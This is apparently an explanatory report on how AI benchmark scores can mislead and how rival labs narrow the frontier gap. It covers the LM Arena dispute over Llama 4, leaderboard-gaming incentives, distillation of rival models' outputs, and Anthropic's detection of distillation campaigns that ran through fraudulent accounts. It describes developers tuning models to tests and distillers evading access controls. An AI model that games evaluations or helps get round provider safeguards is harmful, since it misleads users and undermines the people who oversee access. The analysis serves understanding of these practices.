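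Meta had labelled the high-scoring version experimental. LM Arena replied, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the votes and tightened its policies. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

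The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because score differences between models on the site were often marginal. Maverick had briefly looked like the second-best model in the world, and it was still a decent one. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch's index, which doesn't depend on how much voters like a model's style.

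The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's practices had invited this kind of thing. They examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. In the three months before Llama 4's release, Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site, and Google had privately tested 10 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

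To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. With margins of about 21 points each, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer that can choose which score to publish will publish the higher one.

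The two sides disagreed by a factor of ten about how much private testing could inflate a score. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent, writing in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objected that the larger figure came from a simulation whose result depended entirely on how much spread the researchers had assumed.

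The formula for the best of *N* versions helps settle this. For a model that wins about half its votes, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would look about 14 points too good, which is close to Arena's figure. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times what chance produces, so voters would have to see real differences between the versions.

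If the versions do differ, new votes won't remove the chosen one's advantage, because voters really prefer it. Arena considers this selection a benefit, since it helps developers find their best model. Whether the score flatters the model depends on whether voters prefer it for its quality or its style, and for Llama 4 it seems to have been largely style. Willison also thought Arena had avoided the main issue, that a vendor could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. The public then loses the information in the withdrawn scores.

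Arena has since accepted part of the criticism. Under the April 2026 rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model that a developer tested anonymously is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. It did not adopt the two strongest proposals from Singh and colleagues, a fixed limit on private versions and permanent publication of every score.

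Rankings by vote also depend on which other models take part. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined the effect of adding ten copies of whichever model most helps a chosen one. The chosen model typically rose by one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to 4th. A gap of a few places on such a leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that one model leads another.

### Lags on public and private tests

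The most direct evidence that public scores flatter followers comes from a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The researchers, who run one of the private benchmarks themselves, set thresholds on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart. They measured the time from when the first closed model passed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did, which gave them about 110 gaps.

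Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gave much the same results, except before July 2024, when the Chinese lag was notably longer.

These lags are longer than most estimates partly because a model that passes several thresholds at once closes gaps of different ages, and the study includes each of those gaps in its average. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, V4 Pro's 46% in CAISI's test would have closed a gap of about five months to some closed models and one of eight or nine months to others. Epoch AI compares overall ability instead, so its average of four months does not contradict the study. The contrast between public and private tests is more informative than either figure alone, because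 the researchers measured both the same way.

The study has several weaknesses, and most of them push the measured lag in a known direction.

| Weakness | Likely effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|
| Some "private" tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. | Too long on private tests, if closed models scored too high as a result |
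| To keep questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose setups can have faults that weaken a model. | Too long, mainly on private tests |
| The first model to pass a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones. | Too long |
| No benchmark tests every model, so Claude Opus 4.7 and the researchers judged which gaps to accept. | Too long if a strong open model is missing, too short if a strong closed one is |
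| Developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks use, including private benchmarks. | Too short compared with real work, if followers do this more |

The first two weaknesses affect private tests more than public ones, so inflated public scores probably account for less than the whole four-month difference. The private tests also measure different things from the public ones, which is a bigger problem. The study's reasoning category has the longest lag, and all three of its benchmarks are private. If open-weight models are worse at reasoning puzzles, they would lag on those tests even if nobody had trained on the public ones.

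The researchers suspect that open-weight developers have not filtered all the test questions out of their training data, or have tuned their models to public tests. That seems likely, but this comparison can't show how much either practice contributes. A better design would test the same models on a public half and a secret half of one benchmark. Until someone does that on a large scale, about four months is a reasonable upper estimate of how much open-weight models gain from a test being public. Training for particular types of task could flatter them further, since it raises scores on private tests too.

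### What leaderboards reward

Developers can end up training for tests without any wish to deceive. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen and colleagues treat a leaderboard as a game. Developer *i* has a model of real quality *θ*<sub>i</sub> and chooses how much effort *e*<sub>i</sub> to spend on one benchmark. The score rises with both. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the effort:

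*U*<sub>i</sub> = *R*<sub>rank(i)</sub> − *c*(*e*<sub>i</sub>)

One paper proves that current benchmarks generally create games with no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no developer would do better by changing only its own. For example, suppose developer A's model is slightly better than developer B's and neither has tuned for the test. B can overtake A with a little tuning. A responds by tuning until overtaking would take B more effort than it is worth, and B gives up. But A is then putting in more effort than it needs to stay ahead, so it cuts back, and B has a reason to start again. The ranking therefore depends partly on who tuned last.

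Chen and colleagues propose that the tester train every model on the same small set of tasks, similar to those in the test, before scoring it. This method is known as tune-before-test. Every model then gets most of the easy gains from practice, and further practice adds little. In a case study, after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which nobody tunes for the test and the models rank by real quality.

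A tester can do this with open-weight models but needs the developer's cooperation for a closed one. The choice of practice material also matters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that MMLU's training data focuses on reading comprehension while the exam covers general knowledge, and that in fields such as medicine, experts would have to write the material, which would be expensive. The paper proposes a version of the method that uses reinforcement learning and needs no training set.

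The choice of skills on a leaderboard also affects what developers work on. In Raman and colleagues' model, giving a skill more weight in the ranking makes it more valuable to improve. Their LM Arena data fit the idea that developers respond to visible gaps. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more. They caution that this doesn't prove the leaderboard caused the improvement. The votes alone also can't show how much of the improvement was skill and how much was better tuning to voters.

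### Leaders' scores can be inflated too

Leaders have the same incentives as followers and sometimes better opportunities. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all LM Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a model as judge and is not the leaderboard itself.

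A leader's scores can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that Google's Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark results but was little used as an agent. He presumes that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American developers, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to explain their progress by overfitting alone. Their models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and the machine-learning test WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many others that nobody would bother to train for.

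In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi is harsher and treats an open model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on its quality rather than an estimate. That is a prudent rule for buyers, but applying it only to open models overstates closed models' lead, because closed models' scores should be discounted too.

Test design can also favour one side. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, kept only questions that five models had failed. Suppose that two models each solve half of all tasks. If a test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, they score 100% and 0%. Filtering against five existing models therefore penalises those five and helps any later model.

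Secret tests avoid contamination, but everyone else has to trust whoever runs them. An interested party could choose tasks that suit one side or make mistakes that nobody can find, which is why outsiders can't fully settle the dispute over CAISI's PortBench. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers in advance, then release a random part of the test afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the questions haven't changed and look for errors in them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations outside the leading labs maintain and keep refreshing such tests, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

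### A checklist for a new release

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A reader could check its scores, or any other new model's, as follows.

1. **Start with results from outsiders.** Artificial Analysis' blind comparisons on the GDPval office tasks put K3.1 Pro in a practical tie with the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and Moonshot AI didn't run the test.
2. **Check that every model worked under the same conditions.** For the earlier Kimi K3, Moonshot AI published 35 results but used one of three agent systems depending on the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. In its favour, it published many tests that K3 did not win. Results from a single shared system deserve more weight, such as the 69% that both K3 and its Chinese rival GLM-5.3 scored on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, as 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*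 (2026) reports.
3. **Look for what the announcement leaves out.** Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 gained 13 points on its overall index over the previous Kimi model, while its hallucination rate, which measures how readily it invents an answer, rose from 39% to 51%. Someone who wants K3.1 Pro for factual research should look up that rate before the overall score.
4. **Find out how old the tasks are.** OpenAI released GDPval just over 13 months before K3.1 Pro came out, so Moonshot AI had time to train on similar work. So did Anthropic, which makes this a reason to distrust the absolute level more than the tie.
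5. **Make sure the tested model is the one on offer.** Anyone can download K3.1 Pro and repeat a test, which was not possible with Meta's experimental Maverick. If the scores come from a hosting company, compare at least two hosts.
6. **Investigate tests that disagree.** K3.1 Pro ties for the lead on GDPval but scores 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' overall index. Fable 5.2 itself is only sixth on GDPval, so at least part of the disagreement comes from what the two tests cover.
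7. **Put a range around the lag.** On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. Adding the full four-month difference between private and public tests gives about six months. The true figure for most uses probably lies between the two, and nearer six months for work that looks nothing like a benchmark.

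## How rivals copy a capability and what slows them

Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, two leading Chinese developers, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers can partly make up for their smaller computing budgets by using what the leader has already worked out. They can train on its outputs, rebuild its methods, buy similar training tasks later, hire people who know how the leader did it, or start from open weights. Each method shortens a lead only to the extent that it helps followers more than the leader.

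### Training on a rival's outputs

In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney". Training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*v*) log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*v*)

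where *v* runs over all the tokens. A company that sells access to its model over the internet doesn't reveal these probabilities, so a rival sees only the token the teacher wrote. The sum then shrinks to −log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*), where *y* is that token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this is really training on synthetic data, but the name distillation has stuck.

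Copying a skill this way takes up to five steps.

1. The developer writes prompts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the choice and number of prompts let a developer target specific skills.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally several times each and with its reasoning visible.
3. The developer discards the bad answers.
4. The student learns to predict the remaining text, token by token.
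5. The student practises on its own attempts, through reinforcement learning.

A verifier lets a developer separate a teacher model's right answers from its wrong ones with almost no effort. If the teacher solves a certain kind of maths problem 60% of the time, two in five of its answers would teach the student a mistake. With an answer key, the developer can ask for four answers to each problem and train the student only on the correct ones. It will have at least one correct answer for 97% of such problems (1 − 0.4<sup>4</sup>). To sort legal memos, the developer would need lawyers or a model judge. Otherwise, the student would copy the teacher's errors along with its skill.

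The verifier helps again once the student starts practising. If a student solves a kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing the correct answer that GRPO needs. If copying raises its success rate to 10%, the chance is 81%. Copying can therefore make a follower's model good enough to learn from a verifier on its own. Without a verifier, more of the capability has to come from copying.

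### What the models distilled from R1 gained

DeepSeek also used the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1 to train smaller open-weight models, without reinforcement learning. Several were versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME, MATH (a set of easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

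| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model came within 10 points of R1 on all three tests. Guo and colleagues also trained the same base model at length with reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA. For that base model, training on R1's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

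Epoch AI estimated that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH.

Small models may keep less of R1's score on GPQA than on MATH because GPQA depends on scientific knowledge, which they have less room to store, while MATH depends more on method. This is a likelier explanation than ease of checking, since a program can mark both tests equally easily. Difficulty also matters, as the smallest model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, even though both are maths tests with an answer key.

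Epoch AI's best guess is that, across broader sets of tests, distillation reduces the training needed several-fold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may be better at benchmarks than in general use.

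Three years earlier, distillation had looked much less promising. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters were impressed, because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. But the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning, except at the kinds of task that were common in the training data.

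Since then, both the training data and the student models have improved. R1's distilled models learned from about 4 billion tokens, over 25 times as many as in the earlier study, and the data included the teacher's written-out reasoning. DeepSeek had also filtered the maths and code for correct results, and the students started from stronger base models. The old result still holds in part. Gudibande and colleagues attributed much of the failure to weak base models, and the smallest distilled Qwen model still scores only nine points above random guessing on GPQA.

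### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaching its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Most came from Alibaba, whose requests focused on software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

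| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges alleged | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | September | About 151 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

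Most of this traffic targeted work that a program can largely check. That fits the idea that checkable skills are easier to copy, but followers would want coding skills anyway because AI companies earn much of their money from coding.

Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and to senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations believable, although Anthropic isn't a neutral party. It advocates tighter limits on China's access to chips and has argued that acting against both chip loopholes and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

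Moonshot denies that distillation explains its results. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the company told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that when American officials raised the matter that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

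OpenAI has made similar accusations, and on 30 September it linked a core part of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the three companies replied immediately to Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that The Information's report relies on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it.

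In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. The committees had access to classified briefings and company records, so their conclusion may rest on more than Anthropic's claims. But "much" could mean a fifth of the progress or four-fifths, which makes a big difference to how long a lead would last without copying.

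### Is distillation overrated?

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, thinks people overstate the importance of distillation. The DeepSeek figures support this view, since he considers 150,000 exchanges negligible for a new flagship model. The other two February campaigns were much larger. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the set of examples Olmo 3 was trained to imitate. Lambert accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

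The difficulty for rivals is in using a stronger model's outputs to train their own. Researchers have often found that outputs from a stronger teacher make the student model worse, for reasons nobody fully understands. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap* (2026), say that a leading open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model, because attempts to replace it with a stronger teacher haven't clearly worked.

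Reinforcement learning also limits what a follower can copy, because the follower's model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing, and the model being copied can't produce them for it. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that copies the results can skip some of that computing, but it still needs its own large system to go further.

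The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong model can grade a student model's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that a big training run can include 20 to 40 million attempts, and that sending them all to a rival's best model would be too slow and expensive. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against rubrics, but even if all of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude had been grades, they would cover less than 1% of such a run. A follower could, however, train its own reward model on a modest number of bought grades. Thompson may therefore be partly right about work that has no answer key, where a follower lacks a good grader.

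Lambert and Brand's best argument is that most developers can't match open models such as GLM-5.2, even though anyone can copy them and see their reasoning. This shows that copying isn't enough by itself, but it could still be important for a developer that already has a strong base model, skilled staff and a working reinforcement learning system. Lambert and Brand think a follower can gain a few months in a specific field by using samples from a leader, which is a large share of a four-to-seven-month lag.

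### Hidden reasoning, restricted access and detection

The leading American companies hide most of their models' reasoning because it is the most valuable material for anyone trying to copy them. Anthropic sends it to customers only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects encrypted reasoning if the conversation around it has changed. The check was introduced for new accounts from 31 August 2026, and for Claude Fable 5.2 it covers every account that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface. Only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it later. OpenAI has also tightened its controls. It asked testers to try to recover hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

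Companies also restrict who can use their models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A developer can also withhold its strongest model from the public, which keeps copiers from using it, but the developer then loses sales.

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive requests that target the same skill. It screens requests automatically in two stages, then responds with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. When a request to Claude Fable looks suspicious, Anthropic has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer it and tells the user, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains.

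In October, Anthropic said that these measures had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%, while wrongly flagging less than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The measures may cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue, so it evidently considers the problem serious.

That reduction may overstate the protection. Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. A tenth of 180 million messages would still be 18 million, more than the February total, and DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples for its distilled models. But if those messages no longer include the reasoning, each is much less useful. Copiers can also turn to another company. International Business Times UK's sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI.

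Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. When a model solves a maths problem with a single number as the answer, the answer is easy to check, but the reasoning is nearly everything a copier would want. A coding agent has to edit files and run tests, often on the customer's own computer, so the customer sees each action. ChinaTalk argues that a follower can then check the code by running tests, train on the actions that worked and continue with its own reinforcement learning. A legal memo is as visible as code, but a follower can't tell a sound memo from a merely plausible one without paying someone to read it.

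By late November the defences seemed to be working. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date partly because of safeguards against distillation. According to SBS News' *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* (2026), a Korean summary of The Information's reporting, employees of Chinese AI companies said that obtaining a leading American model's full reasoning was becoming almost impossible. People at DeepSeek estimated that a complete block would widen the gap to nine months, from three to six.

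No published lag can confirm this yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. But Moonshot had launched the model in October and could have collected its training data before the new safeguards took effect.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a rare example of a developer that voluntarily stopped distilling other companies' models. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division to stop, reportedly arguing that copying could keep narrowing the gap with the leader but was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report by The Information that ByteDance also wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was making the company fall behind. This is some evidence that distillation helps even a rich company with its own researchers a good deal, though nobody has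 estimated the delay in months.

### Rebuilding a method that is known to work

A follower can learn that something is possible without seeing a rival's outputs. According to a source who spoke to AI Under Heaven, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared. A follower that knows an approach works can avoid the years a leader may have spent on approaches that failed.

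Epoch AI gives two examples of capabilities being reproduced quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these models, R1, took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Its estimate for o1, which is speculative, is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

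In both cases the followers could easily check their progress, since AlphaFold's predictions can be compared with measured protein shapes and o1's answers with an answer key. A team trying to copy a rival's better AI legal adviser would need experts and time to judge whether each attempt had improved the advice. No case of a rival copying a hard-to-check skill is as well documented, so it isn't clear how much slower this would be.

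Rivals seem to be rebuilding capabilities faster. SemiAnalysis finds that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation, as rivals identify the leader's key advances and reproduce them. The halving can't continue for long, because even a follower who learned the whole recipe on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up in only 64 days, so Moonshot had presumably done much of the work before the closed model it matched came out.

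Followers also still do most of the experimenting themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn everything from a leader's release. Leaders can also copy followers. DeepSeek published GRPO and R1's training method, and better-equipped American companies can use both.

### Buying training environments later

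Followers can also save money on training environments. According to Lambert, a few leading American labs pay very high prices for new environments and datasets, and fast followers, often in China, buy them later for much less. By then the seller has already paid for the software, tasks and verifiers. The buyer still has to train its own model on this material to gain the capability.

This works best for tasks that a program can check, because the purchase includes that program. Lambert expects Chinese labs to keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a test in Artificial Analysis' index. He expects open models to struggle more in accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is more private than the code on public sites. If a seller has promised another customer exclusive use, the follower also has to wait.

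A follower saves a smaller percentage overall than it saves on tasks, because the computing used on each task usually costs more than the task itself. If a task costs the leader $1,000 and a follower $100, and each spends about $2,400 on computing for it, as Mechanize estimates, the follower spends $2,500 in total, about a quarter less than the leader's $3,400.

Resale also explains little of how Chinese developers kept up before 2026. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April, they were surprised at how little outside data the labs seemed to use, although Brand doubts that the labs told them everything. By July they were hearing of new data companies in China and of labs that wanted to buy data.

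### Hiring people

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a large training run stable. This knowledge may be especially useful for skills without a verifier, because much of the method is choosing graders and recognising bad data. These job moves are also the hardest copying route to measure, and nobody seems to have estimated how many months they save a rival.

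Leading developers have an advantage in hiring because they pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Some researchers move to companies with less computing power, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but others move the opposite way. China's position may be improving. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there and that a growing number stay to work. That would strengthen China's own research more than it would help anyone copy a particular American model.

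### Building on open weights

A developer that starts from an open-weight model gets all of the model's skills, including those that nobody knows how to check. It skips pretraining and most of post-training, and can spend its money on the one field it cares about. Lambert and Brand think companies could train Kimi K3 further to match the best Claude and GPT models in many specialised fields. Their prediction is expensive to test because K3 is so large that just loading it takes a full server of high-end chips.

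American companies can learn from Chinese open models in this way too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of the American company Thinking Machines, whose model Inkling drew on the Chinese model Kimi. Sequoia stresses that this was legal, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models' outputs.

Open weights mainly help weaker developers catch up with stronger followers. A newcomer that starts from the best open model still has to close the gap between that model and the frontier. With a verifier, it can close part of that gap through its own reinforcement learning. In a field like law, it needs expert feedback, which is easier to get if it has lawyers as customers.

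### Does computing power decide?

Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Rebuilding rivals' work and hiring their staff help leaders as well as followers. Distillation probably reduces the computing power followers need several-fold, but that is less than the tenfold difference in computing power between them and the leader. A leader with more chips can also run more experiments, so Epoch AI sees little reason to expect followers to invent better methods than the leader does.

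One can test this against the observed lags. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing as the Chinese labs and that this alone should put China about 13 months behind, according to ChinaTalk. If each doubling of computing is worth the same number of months, the lag *L* for a computing ratio *R* is

*L* = *k* log<sub>2</sub> *R*

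Since log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4, *k* is 13/4 = 3.25 months per doubling. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, which this formula equates to having four times as many chips. The comparison with actual lags depends heavily on the ratio. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ratio of five between the two countries.

| American computing advantage | Lag expected from computing alone | Months left to explain if the real lag is 7 | Months left to explain if the real lag is 4 |
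|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the leading models by seven months on average over the long run, and that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. If the American advantage in computing is tenfold, followers have made up between about a third and just under two-thirds of the lag that computing alone predicts. The formula predicts a four-month lag for a developer with a little under half of the leader's computing. Epoch AI's conclusion still holds because followers remain behind, but they are much closer than computing alone would predict.

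Two other estimates of what distillation contributes are similar. The one from inside DeepSeek implies three to six months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which also implies up to six months. But cheaper environments, rebuilt methods and the followers' own inventions must also account for some of the unexplained months.

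The comparison also exaggerates the followers' handicap. Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese labs have far fewer customers, so they can put more of their chips into research. Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. On private tests, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind in the study of 17 benchmarks, close to the 10.8 months that a tenfold computing gap would predict. The agreement is rough because the study counted lags in a way that makes them longer, but it raises the possibility that copying helps mostly on familiar kinds of test.

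The UK's AI Security Institute put Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. Computing can't easily explain the shorter lag, since Epoch AI tentatively guessed in April that the overall computing gap had not changed much. The alleged distillation grew enormously over the same period, but Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese labs also gained access to many more advanced chips, so either the distillation or the chips could be responsible.

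Both advantages are now under pressure. Since 19 November, a US rule has required overseas data centres to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing on advanced American chips. According to The Business Times' source, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The source thinks Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. With the chip rule and the new safeguards arriving within weeks of each other, a longer lag in 2027 won't by itself show which one caused it. How the lag varies across skills might, because a shortage of chips should slow followers on nearly everything, while an end to distillation should hurt most on the skills they copied most heavily, such as agentic coding.

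## Whether leads fade faster on skills that are easy to check

Nobody has published a direct test of whether leads fade faster on skills that are easy to check. The closest evidence is a theoretical model with data from a voting site, and separate measurements of lags on individual skills. The results are mixed, and some of the most quoted evidence for the claim looks much weaker when leads are measured in months instead of points.

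### A game between developers

In the game that Raman and colleagues describe, each of *N* developers decides how much to invest in each skill *k*. Developer *i*'s investments *x*<sub>i</sub> produce ability levels *θ*<sub>i</sub> through a production function *F*<sub>i</sub>, which describes how well that developer turns money into ability. Its payoff is

*u*<sub>i</sub> = [1/(*N* − 1)] Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> σ(*θ*<sub>ik</sub> − *θ*<sub>jk</sub>) − *c*(Σ<sub>k</sub> *x*<sub>ik</sub>)

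Here σ(*θ*<sub>ik</sub> − *θ*<sub>jk</sub>) is the chance that *i* beats rival *j* on skill *k*, *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that skill, and *c* is the cost of everything *i* invests. A developer benefits from ability only relative to its rivals, so it wants to win as many comparisons as it can, averaged over rivals and weighted by skill, without spending too much.

Rival developers with the same production function can be identical in equilibrium, and under some further conditions, those with nearly identical functions end up nearly identical. Developers can also end up alike when their production functions differ a lot, because they all face the same weights. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two developers invest in completely different inputs and still end up with almost the same mix of skills.

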